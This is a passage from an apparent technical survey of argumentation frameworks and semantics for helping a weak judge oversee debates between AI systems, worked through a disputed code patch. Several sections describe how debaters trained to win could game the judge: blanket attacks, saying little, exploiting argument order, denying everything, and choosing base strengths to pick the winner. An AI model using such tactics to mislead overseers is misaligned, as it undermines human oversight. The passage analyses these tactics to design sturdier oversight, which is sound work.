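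Some higher scores come from an easier task. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 could tell whether an argument was for or against a given thesis with 91.9% accuracy on one collection of debates and 78.0% on another. This kind of classification would show that c and h both favour the patch, but not that c answers the objection about simultaneous writes and h the one about old clients. The models in the study also had trouble recognising implicit criticism. Smaller models do worse at mining in general, which matters if the overseer wants a small, trusted model to draw the graph. In *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters averaged an F1 of 0.35 over sixteen mining tasks.

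Asking models about two arguments at a time appears to work better than asking them for an overall verdict. In a test reported in *GRASP* (2026), six models judged pairs of arguments from human-written debates, and their judgments recovered which counterpoint answered which point. Their direct rankings of arguments, by contrast, were unstable. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of arguments. The parliamentary debates had up to 198 arguments each, which makes up to 39,006 ordered pairs.

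Cunningham and colleagues halve that number by assuming that an argument can attack only earlier ones, and *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) adopts the same rule. The rule is reasonable for a record of speeches, but it would be a mistake in a contest between debaters, because nothing could attack the last argument and whoever spoke last would always have at least one surviving argument. Pirozelli and colleagues' system has a related limitation, because it does not allow loops and merges some of the parts that form one. That prevents circular reasoning in an essay, but when two debaters attack each other's arguments, their attacks also form a loop.

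A model can also add arguments that nobody made. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* compares several methods on six collections of debates. One existing method, in which the model generates its own arguments for and against a claim, had an accuracy of about 65%, compared with 74.4% for simply asking the model. A new method that built the graph around the original speakers reached 78.4%. These results give only limited support for staying close to the transcript, because the best method without a graph scored 77.0% and the new method also let the model add its own reasons.

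### Errors that change the verdict

A few arrows matter far more than the rest, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a graph is good enough. With all six arrows in place, nothing attacks d, so d is accepted and defeats c. With c defeated, b is accepted and defeats a, so the patch is not safe to merge.

Suppose the model misses the arrow from d to c. All seven arguments are still in the graph, including Bob's statement about the lock, but nothing attacks c any more, so c is accepted and b is defeated. The argument about old clients is also defeated, because h and i attack it. That leaves a accepted, and the graph supports merging a patch that loses data. Of the six arrows, only this one and the one from b to a would reverse the verdict if missing. A model that drew five of the six correctly would score 83% and could still give the wrong answer.

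The missing arrow is also easy to overlook. If the model records c only as "there is a lock", then "the code releases the lock before the write" does not contradict it, and the two may look unrelated. They conflict only if we add a premise that Alice never stated, that the code holds the lock during the write. Pirozelli and colleagues' system tries to supply such premises, but they warn that some are trivial. In a contest, supplying a premise that Alice never accepted also risks giving Bob an easy target. It would be safer to ask Alice whether she accepts the premise and to enter her answer in her commitment store.

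An invented attack can do as much damage. Since c and d are both about the lock and support opposite sides, a model might draw attacks both ways between them. A cautious rule would then leave all four arguments, a, b, c and d, undecided, and the judge would see a deadlock even though Bob should have won.

Arguments h and i are both arguments that old clients are not a problem, so a program that combines related points could easily merge them. But Bob has accepted h and still disputes i. If the merged argument counts as disputed, the record no longer shows that he conceded h, and the judge may spend time finding out which code the old clients use.

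A graph built from a summary is more likely to leave out attacks. Cunningham and colleagues built graphs from parliamentary debates and from language models' summaries of those debates, then calculated how strongly each graph supported each proposal, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proposal on simplifying regulation scored 0.47 in the full debate, which indicates slight opposition, but 0.89 in a summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 that kept three supporting points and only one objection.

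Automatic checks catch a different class of error. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) deliberately damaged graphs, for instance by duplicating a label or pointing an arrow at an argument that did not exist. A language model caught nearly all of the damage. It also wrongly flagged 11 of 112 correct graphs, sometimes because it treated an exception to an argument as support for it, and it gave a different verdict on about 6% of the correct graphs when it checked them again. Ordinary code found every planted defect in about a millisecond per graph and raised no false alarms. But neither test included a plausible arrow that was missing or wrong. The patch graph without the arrow from d to c is well formed, so ordinary code would accept it.

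They also propose flagging any graph whose main claim comes out defeated or undecided. This suits an essay, whose author presumably meant to defend the claim, but in a dispute the main claim should sometimes be defeated.

### Building the structure during the debate

An overseer can make the debaters write their arguments in a structured form from the start, instead of reconstructing them afterwards. In CHAL, the system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, each debater keeps a graph of its position, with a main thesis and separate entries for claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. Every entry has a label, a list of the entries it depends on and a strength from 0 to 1. Further entries record open uncertainties and possible objections.

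In each round, a debater challenges specific entries in the other's graph, and the defender refutes the challenge, concedes it or defers. A separate model, the adjudicator, then rules for one side or leaves the point unresolved. If the challenge succeeds, the defender has to weaken something in its graph. No entry can be stronger than the weakest entry it depends on. If Alice had to lower her assumption about the lock to 0.3, a program would automatically set 0.3 as the maximum strength for her claim that simultaneous writes can't happen.

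This removes much of the guesswork about what an attack targets, since the challenger has to name the entry. The scoring suits a weak judge less well. The strength of the thesis is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. One claim of strength 1 gives the thesis a strength of 0.5, while four claims of strength 0.8 give it 0.64. A debater with a single decisive point can raise the score by adding weaker ones, which widens the dispute instead of narrowing it.

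The experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini on questions without agreed answers, such as whether free will exists, so they can't show that the structure leads to the truth. The results depended heavily on how the adjudicator scored the arguments. An empiricist debater scored higher than one who believed in the supernatural when the adjudicator considered only logic, but lower when it considered only ethics, although the arguments were similar.

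### Who draws the graph, and who can object

The debaters know best what they meant, and Bob has a strong incentive to add the arrow from d to c. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system that relies on this kind of knowledge. Several AI agents with different business goals interpret the same past event, such as a discount for a client, and file attacks on one another's interpretations. An arbiter then computes which interpretations survive, without judging whether any attack is good. A debater trained to win could exploit such an arbiter by attacking everything the other side said. Sadowski and Chudziak regard the reliability of the attacks as the main open problem.

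A third model has no side to defend, but it makes the mistakes described above. The debaters could correct them if each saw a draft of the graph and could propose adding or removing an arrow, with a reason. If the other debater disagreed, the arrow would stay in the graph, marked as uncertain. Baba and Chudziak's results suggest limiting such debates to doubtful cases. Having two models debate the 14% of pairs that a first model was least confident about raised the average F1 from 0.562 to 0.585. Having them debate every pair gave 0.561, no better than the first model alone. But the researchers' program had assigned those debaters the labels they argued for, and debaters with a stake in the verdict might contest many more arrows.

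The judge is poorly placed to draw the whole graph, because that requires following the entire dispute, and the graph is meant for judges who can't. Ruling on a single arrow is much easier if the question is conditional. The judge can see that the lock gives no protection if the code releases it before the write, even without knowing when the code releases it. If Alice thinks that ruling is wrong, she should have to say why in a new argument that attacks d, for example that a second lock covers the write. The judge can check that in the code too.

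## Working out which arguments stand

The patch dispute is now a graph of seven arguments and six attacks. To work out which arguments stand, the overseer has to choose a semantics. A semantics uses only the attacks, so everyone who applies the same one to the same graph gets the same result, whatever they think of the patch. Dung defined the four standard ones in 1995. All four give the same result for the patch graph as drawn so far, but their results can differ once arguments attack each other in a circle.

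### Positions that can defend themselves

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks a member of the set. This is a weak requirement. The set {a, d} is conflict-free even though it combines Alice's claim that the patch is safe with Bob's claim that the code releases the lock too early, and contains no argument that answers b or g.

A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. For example, {c, h} defends a, because c attacks b and h attacks g. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its own members. Alice's position {a, c, h} is not admissible, because d attacks c and nothing attacks d. Bob's position {b, d} is admissible, since only c attacks b, and d attacks c.

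An extension is a set that a semantics allows one to accept. The four standard kinds are:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. Bob's {b, d} falls short, because nothing attacks h or i, so any set defends them. Adding them gives {b, d, h, i}, which is complete.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. There is always exactly one.
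- A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any further and stay admissible. There is always at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. There may be none.

### Computing the grounded extension

The characteristic function F takes a set of arguments S and returns every argument that S defends:

F(S) = {x : for every y that attacks x, some z in S attacks y}

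To find the grounded extension of a finite graph, we start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly until the result stops changing. The table shows this calculation for the patch graph, first with Bob's argument d about the early release of the lock and then without it.

| Step | With d | Without d |
|---|---|---|
| Start | { } | { } |
| First application of F | {d, h, i} | {c, h, i} |
| Second application | {b, d, h, i} | {a, c, h, i} |
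| Third application | {b, d, h, i} | {a, c, h, i} |

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments with no attackers. With d in the graph, these are d, h and i. At the second step, d defends b against c, and a never enters because nothing in the set attacks b. Without d, c enters at the first step, and c and h then defend a.

A labelling gives the same result in a form that a judge may find easier to read. An argument is in if all its attackers are out, out if at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. With d present, b, d, h and i are in, and a, c and g are out. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin) also describes a numbering that shows how far each result lies from an argument with no attackers. The numbers are 1 for d, 2 for c, 3 for b and 4 for a. A judge who wants to know why a is out can follow the numbers down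 from a to d. Every argument in a grounded extension can be traced back in this way to arguments that nothing attacks.

### Arguments that nobody attacks

The chain ends at d. Alice disputes d but has given no argument against it, so it stands. The judge has not read the code, and the calculation would give the same result if Bob had invented the early release.

Dung took this feature from ordinary argument and summed it up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two people from countries at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government does not recognise his. She replies that his government does not recognise hers either. He then says that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it, and the exchange stops there. The grounded extension contains both of his arguments,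 although nobody has offered any evidence of terrorism.

In a dispute between AI systems, this default can mislead the judge in two ways. A false argument stands if the opponent doesn't answer it, and a real flaw has no effect on the result if nobody names it. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, the patch loses data, but the graph still supports merging it. Obfuscated arguments are the worst case, because neither debater can name the flaw. The label "in" therefore means only that an argument has survived the attacks the debaters made, which may be few.

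An argument can also be assessed by counting the ways an opponent could weaken its standing by adding something new to the graph. Prakken (2024) uses this measure in *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*. He calls it dialectical strength and distinguishes it from how well the premises support the conclusion and from how persuasive the argument is. On this measure, Alice's original argument is fairly exposed, because an opponent can undermine, undercut or rebut it.

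That warns the overseer about arguments that stand only because the debate was short. But it would make a bad reward. Prakken observes that many decision-makers justify their decisions as sparsely as possible to reduce the chance of a successful appeal. A debater trained to leave few openings could likewise learn to say so little that its opponent has nothing to attack. The rules of critical discussion work against this by requiring debaters to give a reason on request.

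### Arguments that attack each other

Suppose Alice now answers d with a new argument, e, that the code holds the lock until the write is finished. The two claims are contradictory and neither outranks the other, so d and e attack each other.

Applying F to the empty set now gives only {h, i}, and applying it again adds nothing. The argument about old clients, g, is still out. The other five arguments, including the main one, are undecided, because settling any of them requires first choosing between d and e.

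| Semantics | Extensions of the graph with e added |
|---|---|
| Complete | {h, i}; {b, d, h, i}; {a, c, e, h, i} |
| Grounded | {h, i} |
| Preferred | {b, d, h, i}; {a, c, e, h, i} |
| Stable | {b, d, h, i}; {a, c, e, h, i} |

The preferred extensions are the two positions someone could coherently hold. In one, the code releases the lock early, simultaneous writes lose data and the patch is unsafe. In the other, the code holds the lock, simultaneous writes can't happen and the patch is safe.

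When there are several extensions, we also need a rule for combining them. Sceptical acceptance requires an argument to be in every extension, and credulous acceptance requires it to be in at least one. Under preferred semantics, h and i are sceptically accepted, and every argument except g is credulously accepted. Credulous acceptance is too weak to serve as a standard of proof, since here it would accept both that the patch is safe and that the lock fails.

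### Which semantics suits an overseer

Stable semantics is a poor choice because a debater can leave the graph with no stable extension by adding an argument that attacks itself and that nothing else attacks. No conflict-free set can contain that argument, and no set that leaves it out can attack it. If there are no extensions, every argument is trivially in all of them and is therefore sceptically accepted, so the patch comes out as both safe and unsafe. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* therefore defines a stricter version of sceptical acceptance that also requires at least one extension to exist. That prevents the contradiction, but one self-attacking argument could still leave the judge without a verdict on anything.

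The main choice is between grounded and preferred semantics, and it matters only if the graph contains cycles. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied both to negotiations between language models over software requirements. In one example, a model responsible for safety argues for 500 milliseconds to verify a self-driving car's sensor data, and a model responsible for efficiency argues for combining the sensor data within 30. Each critique attacks a proposal, and each refinement attacks both the original proposal and the critique. Graphs built this way from pairs of models had no cycles, so the two semantics gave identical results. Also allowing attacks between arguments from different pairs created cycles, and the two semantics then gave different results.

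The agreement in the first case is weak evidence for either semantics, because if a refinement attacks the critique and the critique can't attack it back, the refinement wins by design unless someone raises a new objection. Independent evaluators rated the justifications from Cheng and colleagues' system higher than those from a system without formal argumentation, at 4.32 against 3.07. These ratings are evidence of how well the system explains its decisions, not of whether the decisions are correct.

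Debaters in a real dispute will contradict each other, so an overseer should expect cycles. Grounded semantics gives one answer, takes comparatively little compute, and never accepts an argument whose only defence is circular. But it may leave most arguments undecided. When Alice added e, a bare denial, her main claim went from out to undecided, and a losing debater could do the same every time.

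Preferred semantics does not solve that problem, because the main claim is in one extension but not the other. Comparing the two extensions does show that Alice and Bob still agree the old clients are retired, and that everything else depends on when the code releases the lock. This comparison becomes less useful as contradictions multiply, because ten independent contradictions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, preferred extensions.

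Preferred semantics can also settle questions that grounded semantics leaves open. Suppose someone objects that the patch slows down the nightly backup. Alice says that the backup now runs only at weekends. Bob, who has other reasons to oppose the patch, says that the team has stopped running it altogether. They contradict each other, so under grounded semantics both claims and the objection are undecided. Under preferred semantics the objection is out in both positions, so the judge doesn't need to know whether Alice or Bob is right. This saves work but is risky, because Alice and Bob could both be wrong and the backup could still run every night.

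It seems best to take the verdict from the grounded extension and use the preferred extensions to show the judge what remains open. An "undecided" result should lead to a check, because treating it as a draw would give debaters a reason to deny everything.

### Strengths instead of verdicts

In the semantics so far, every successful attack defeats its target. In a graph with no cycles, one weak objection that nobody answers defeats even the strongest argument. Graded semantics give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and many also let arguments support each other. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, by Rago, Toni and colleagues, introduced DF-QuAD, the graded semantics that researchers have most often combined with language models.

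Each argument starts with a base strength, B, which is how strong it is before anyone responds. DF-QuAD combines the final strengths of its attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into a single number:

A = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporters into a number S in the same way, and with no attackers or no supporters the corresponding number is 0. The argument's final strength is then:

- B − B × (A − S), if the attack is stronger;
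- B + (1 − B) × (S − A), if the support is stronger;
- B, if they are equal.

Suppose Alice's main argument has a base strength of 0.5. Bob attacks it with an argument of strength 0.8, and Alice supports it with one of strength 0.6, for example that an experienced reviewer approved the patch. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the main argument's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. A second attacker of strength 0.5 would raise the combined attack strength A from 0.8 to 0.9 and lower the final strength to 0.35. If a claim needs a strength above 0.5 to count as true, Alice loses in both cases.

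The formula works from the outermost arguments inwards, so it needs a graph without cycles. It cannot evaluate d and e while they attack each other. Other graded methods can handle cycles. One of them, called quadratic energy, adjusts all the strengths gradually until they settle.

Graded strengths can also hide the crux of a dispute. If all seven arguments in the patch graph start at 0.5 and only the attacks count, DF-QuAD gives the main argument a final strength of 0.27 with d and 0.33 without it. Under grounded semantics, d reversed the verdict. Here it changes the score by about 0.05, and the patch fails in both cases, because defeating an objection can never raise an argument above its base strength. If all seven start at 1 instead, the final strength is 0 with d and 1 without it, which matches the grounded result. The arrows are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes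 entirely from the starting strengths.

### Where the starting strengths come from

In most of the systems built so far, a language model supplies them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ArgLLM. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, then rates each argument's validity from 0 to 100%. A deeper version also generates an argument for and against each of those two arguments. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's strength, and the program calls the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

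One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, those two arguments would have raised it only to 0.575. DF-QuAD gives 0.75 if the claim starts at about 0.71, so most of the final score came from the starting score rather than the arguments.

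In Freedman and colleagues' tests, accuracy depended on this starting estimate. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. ArgLLM scored 83% when the model estimated the claim's base strength and 74% when the claim started at 0.5. On claims based on common misconceptions, a smaller model, Mixtral, scored 77% when asked directly, 81% with an estimated base strength and 72% with a base strength of 0.5. In both cases, the arguments alone did worse than the model's direct answer.

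In the worked case above, with an attack of 0.8 and support of 0.6, raising the claim's base strength from 0.5 to 0.7 raises its final strength from 0.4 to 0.56, which reverses the verdict without anyone making a new argument. Research on the "inverse problem" shows that this weakness is general. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (Oren, Yun and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that takes a graph and a desired ranking of its arguments, then searches for base strengths that produce that ranking. The algorithm covers several graded methods, though not DF-QuAD. *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) solves the related problem of finding base strengths that give each argument a chosen final strength, for a whole family of such methods. Whoever sets the base strengths may therefore be able to choose the winner without changing the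 graph.

This rules out letting the debaters rate their own arguments. A weak judge can't rate them either, because if it could, there would be little need for the debate. If a third model supplies the ratings, its opinion of the dispute affects the verdict, and the numbers make that opinion look more precise than it is.

The usual answer is that people can correct the numbers. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base strength of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. In one of their examples, a user noticed bad reasoning in an attacking argument and cut its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected a wrong answer. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) extends this to repeated decisions. Its system builds general graphs from clinical guidelines on brain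 tumours, so a doctor who corrects a score for one patient also corrects it for later patients to whom the same argument applies. But whoever makes the correction has to recognise a bad argument, which is reasonable to expect of a doctor reading guidelines and much less so of a judge who can't follow the subject. Such a judge would do better to correct only what they have checked, for example by setting d to 1 after reading the relevant lines of code.

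### Whether a semantics helps models decide

ArgLLM did not reliably beat asking the model directly, but it also did not use what anyone else had said. Han, Xiong and Ma, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, kept the graded semantics and changed its inputs. In Qnt-Arg, their method that builds the graph around the original speakers, a language model gives each argument two separate ratings, one for how valid it is and one for how strongly it bears on its target. A program then applies a version of DF-QuAD that uses both ratings. The main claim's base strength, which they call the prior, comes from a decision model, a system that gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

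They tested it on 2,186 questions from six collections of debates, including Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The table gives the overall accuracy. The methods that build a graph used two levels of arguments.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.64% |
| Asking the language model directly | 74.38% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral prior of 0.5 | 74.75% |
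| Giving the Qnt-Arg graph to a language model to judge | 75.07% |
| Asking the decision model directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.41% |

With only one level of arguments, ArgLLM scored 65.69% and Qnt-Arg 78.32%, so the extra depth made little difference. Qnt-Arg beat the decision model by 1.42 percentage points, or about 31 more correct answers. Without the prior, Qnt-Arg scored 3.66 points lower, barely better than the language model's direct answer. So, as with ArgLLM, much of its accuracy comes from an opinion formed before the program does any formal reasoning. The graph did improve on that opinion, and Qnt-Arg helped most when the decision model was unsure. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

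In a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, two rebuttals were enough to change the predicted winner. The decision model gave the side in favour a 0.385 chance of winning over more of the audience. Adding the graph without the two rebuttals raised this to 0.492, which still predicted a loss. Including them raised it to 0.526, which correctly predicted a win. An overseer would want to know that the verdict depended on those rebuttals, but the final score doesn't show it.

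In most of the six collections, the results also measure how well a method predicts the winner, such as the side that changed more of the audience's minds or persuaded the court. A method could become very good at this without getting any better at finding out which side was telling the truth, which is what a judge of AI debaters needs to know.

Fact-checking is a closer match. Han and colleagues built a second method for it, Qlt-Arg, which treats each retrieved piece of evidence as an argument. When two pieces contradict each other, the one a model rates as more credible attacks the other. A program computes the grounded extension. A language model then receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and the list of accepted items, and answers the question.

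One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article beneath it said violent vomiting had caused the tear. A model that saw only the evidence answered yes. In Qlt-Arg, the article scored 0.62 for credibility and the headline 0.40, so the article defeated the headline, and the same model answered no.

On a collection of questions with conflicting sources, Qlt-Arg was right 80.33% of the time, compared with 78.23% for the same model with the same ten pieces of evidence and no annotations. Giving the model the list of accepted items without the credibility scores reduced accuracy to 76.72%, so the semantics helped only when combined with the scores it was based on. On another collection, using Qlt-Arg for every question made the answers slightly worse. The grounded extension accepted all the evidence in 73% to 94%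 of cases, depending on the collection, so it often added no information. Using Qlt-Arg only when it rejected some evidence produced more consistent gains, between 0.17 and 3.08 points over the plain model.

### Whether models can do without the calculation

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models weigh arguments the way a graded semantics does. If they did, there would be little reason to compute one. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The arguments came from the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men* and from 19 debates on DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against various proposals. People had already marked which arguments attack or support which. The researchers removed those marks, gave the models a numbered list of the arguments in their original order, and asked for a ranking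 by strength. They compared each ranking with one that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the marked attacks and supports, with every base strength set to 0.5.

The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With a plain instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on both collections. With three worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, the averages rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. With the plain instruction, the correlation fell from 0.25 for the act with 11 arguments to −0.02 for the act with 33.

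The models also relied on the order of the arguments. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the lists without changing who attacked whom, which doesn't change the QuAD ranking. With the best instructions, Llama's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. If a model like this judged a debate, a debater could gain an advantage by choosing when to make a point.

A model could judge arguments well and still have a low correlation with QuAD. With every base strength set to 0.5, QuAD starts a silly argument and an excellent one at the same strength, so a model that noticed the difference would score lower. The four models are from 2024, and larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones, so current models would probably score higher. The drop after shuffling is stronger evidence of poor judgment, because the arguments themselves had not changed.

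Han and colleagues' results suggest that it is worth running the calculation in code even when a model is given the graph. They gave a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the arguments, the links, all the strengths and the prior, and asked it to decide. It scored 75.07%, which was worse than the prior alone, while the formula scored 78.41% with the same information.

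## Finding the claim on which the outcome turns

Two arguments in the patch graph are still in dispute: that the code releases the lock before the write (d) and that old clients use other code (i). The judge could investigate both, but only one can affect whether the patch is safe to merge. The closest formal counterpart of a crux comes from work on incomplete frameworks, which are graphs where some arguments or attacks may turn out to be absent.

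### Trying every way the dispute could end

*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* defines an incomplete framework as four sets: certain arguments, uncertain arguments, certain attacks and uncertain attacks. For the patch, the certain arguments are {a, b, c, g, h} and the uncertain ones are {d, i}. Alice's later argument e only denies d, so marking d as uncertain replaces e. All six attacks are certain, meaning that each holds whenever both of its arguments are present.

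A completion marks each uncertain part as present or absent, which leaves an ordinary graph. Here, "absent" means the judge found the argument's premise false and struck the argument out. Two uncertain arguments give four completions, and grounded semantics gives one result for each.

| Early release (d) | Other code (i) | Grounded extension | Status of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | {b, d, h, i} | Out |
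| Present | Absent | {b, d, h} | Out |
| Absent | Present | {a, c, h, i} | In |
| Absent | Absent | {a, c, h} | In |

The main argument, a, is in exactly when d is absent. The claim about other code (i) doesn't affect whether a is in, because Bob has conceded that old clients are retired (h), which already defeats his objection about them. So d is the crux, and the judge can ignore i even if most of the debate was about it.

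An argument has a stable status if its status is the same in every completion. (This sense of "stable" is unrelated to stable extensions.) Argument a does not yet have a stable status, but it will once the judge has read the relevant lines of code, whatever they contain. The judge can then stop, even though i is still in dispute.

This result depends on recording Bob's concession correctly. If h were also uncertain, i could affect the outcome, because with the lock working and h removed, the patch would be safe only if old clients use other code.

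### Which uncertainties are relevant

An uncertain argument or attack is relevant if settling it can help make the main argument's status stable. Formally, a partial completion settles some of the uncertain parts and leaves others open. It is minimal for a given status if it fixes the main argument at that status and reopening any settled part would let the status change. Adding an uncertain argument is relevant to a status if some minimal partial completion for that status includes the argument, and removing it is relevant if some such completion removes it. In the patch graph, the only minimal partial completion that fixes a as out adds d and leaves i open, while the only one that fixes a as in removes d and also leaves i open.

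*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* also proves that a simpler test is equivalent. An uncertain part is relevant if, for at least one way of settling all the others, the main argument's status depends on whether that part is present. In the example, the only uncertain part besides i is d. Whether d is present or absent, i doesn't change the main argument's status, so i is not relevant.

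The number of completions doubles with each uncertain part, so trying them all by hand soon becomes impossible. Odekerken's *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* presents the first algorithms that list all the relevant additions and removals under grounded and complete semantics. The algorithms translate the test for relevance into logical rules and use a general-purpose solver to look for a completion in which the uncertain part makes a difference.

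### When one answer is not enough

A relevant claim is not always a crux. Suppose Alice adds that a database lock also prevents simultaneous writes, and Bob replies that the code releases this one early too. Either lock alone would protect the data. If the judge finds that the original lock works, the patch is safe and the database lock doesn't matter. If the judge finds that the code releases the original lock early, they must also check the database lock to decide whether the patch is safe. Checking one lock settles the dispute only if that lock works, as Alice claims.

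Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, define a stricter notion, strong relevance, for steps that are part of every route to stability. Their definition concerns whether a whole set of arguments is an extension, but the idea extends easily to a single argument. The judge must confirm both early releases to establish that the patch is unsafe, so both are strongly relevant to that verdict. Refuting either one is enough to establish that the patch is safe, so neither is strongly relevant to that verdict. Strong relevance thus identifies checks that the judge can't avoid, but one such check may not be enough to establish the verdict.

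In other disputes, no single claim settles the outcome. Suppose the only worry about a patch is how it handles dates. The debaters disagree about whether the server now writes dates in a new format, and about whether the app reads the new format or the old one. The patch is safe if the server and the app use the same format. The graph contains two objections to the patch. One is that the server writes the new format while the app reads the old one, and the other is the reverse. Each objection fails if either part of it is false.

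The main argument is in when both disputed claims are true or both are false, and out otherwise. Learning whether the server writes the new format leaves the main question as open as before. Both claims are relevant, but neither is a crux. The judge needs to receive them as a pair, because checking only one would waste time.

The overseer should therefore give the judge every claim that a minimal partial completion settles, rather than a single relevant claim. That is one claim for the original patch and two for the date formats. In a dispute spread over dozens of claims, there could be more than the judge can check.

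### Explanations designed for other purposes

Several other definitions identify the arguments responsible for a result. Most were meant to explain verdicts, and a judge who used them would not necessarily make the right check. We can compare them on the full patch graph, where d and i are both present and a is rejected.

*Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, by Niskanen and Järvisalo, defines two ways to account for a rejected argument. A diagnosis is a set of arguments whose removal would make the rejected argument acceptable. An explanation is a set of arguments that keeps it rejected whichever of the other arguments are present. In the patch example, removing either b or d would make a acceptable, so each is a smallest diagnosis. The smallest explanation contains both, because b attacks a and d defeats the only defence against b. The definitions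 use credulous acceptance and do not cover grounded semantics, but the results are the same here because the patch graph has no cycles.

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, instead distinguish two kinds of explanation for a rejection. An argument is necessary if removing it would lead to acceptance, which again gives b and d. A set of arguments is sufficient if accepting it would be enough to cause the rejection. This second definition also covers g, the objection about old clients, because accepting g would defeat a, even though h has already defeated g in this graph.

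Strong explanations instead show why an argument is accepted. *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Ulbricht and Wallner) defines one as a set of arguments that keeps a target argument acceptable whichever other arguments are present. The patch graph has no strong explanation for a, because a is rejected, but b and d together form one for Bob's objection, b.

In a graded framework, one can look for the argument whose removal most changes the main argument's strength. The last row of the table shows the result under DF-QuAD, with all seven arguments starting at 0.5 and a itself excluded as a candidate for removal.

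| Method | What it picks out | Result for the patch graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Disputed claims that could change the status of a | d |
| Smallest diagnosis | The fewest arguments whose removal would rescue a | b, or d |
| Smallest explanation | The fewest arguments that keep a rejected | b and d together |
| Necessary arguments | Arguments whose removal would each rescue a | b and d |
| Sufficient arguments | Single arguments that would defeat a if accepted | b, d or g |
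| Strong explanation | The fewest arguments that keep b accepted | b and d together |
| Graded influence | The argument that most changes the strength of a | b (0.16); c and d change it by 0.05 each, and g, h and i by 0.04 each |

Only relevance gives the judge d alone, because it is the only method that distinguishes disputed arguments from agreed ones. Alice answers b with her argument about the lock, but she doesn't deny that the tests leave out simultaneous writes, so checking whether they do would be pointless. The search for diagnoses could probably be changed to make the same distinction. Niskanen and Järvisalo translate the graph into logical formulas and use a solver to drop as few removable clauses as possible. If an overseer made the clauses for agreed arguments fixed, the solver could drop only clauses for disputed arguments, and the smallest diagnosis would be d.

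Explanations suit a judge who already has a verdict and wants to know which arguments it rests on. If b and d are both right, no combination of the other arguments in the graph can save the patch. Explanations can be long, however. Among the benchmark graphs that Niskanen and Järvisalo could solve, the smallest explanation had more than 50 arguments only in one family of artificial graphs, where it sometimes had more than 4,000.

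A search for necessary arguments can find none. In one of Borg and Bex's examples, three different arguments are each sufficient for a rejection and none is necessary. Similarly, if Bob had two separate objections that nobody could answer, the rejection would stand even if either one were removed. A judge might then take the empty list of necessary arguments to mean that there was no reason for the rejection, when in fact the rejection was secure.

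A strong explanation can omit an argument that an ordinary defence would need. Ulbricht and Wallner's example is a debate in 2020 about holding a conference online to avoid spreading disease. Someone objects that online meetings are not the same as meeting in person. Another participant replies that this is true but not a good enough reason in 2020. A third rejects both points because flying harms the environment, and a fourth says that such a small community has little effect on the climate. The proposal survives whether or not the environmental argument is sound. If it is sound, it defeats the objection about meeting in person, and if it isn't, the reply about 2020 does. The judge therefore doesn't need to form an opinion about the climate. But Ulbricht and Wallner also show that even a minimal strong explanation can contain arguments that attack each other, so the judge can't always read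 it as one coherent case.

Graded influence is the least useful of these for finding a crux. Removing i changes the strength of a by 0.04, almost as much as removing d does, even though i cannot affect the grounded verdict. If every argument instead starts with a strength of 1, removing i does not change the strength of a. So whoever chooses the starting strengths influences which claim the judge checks.

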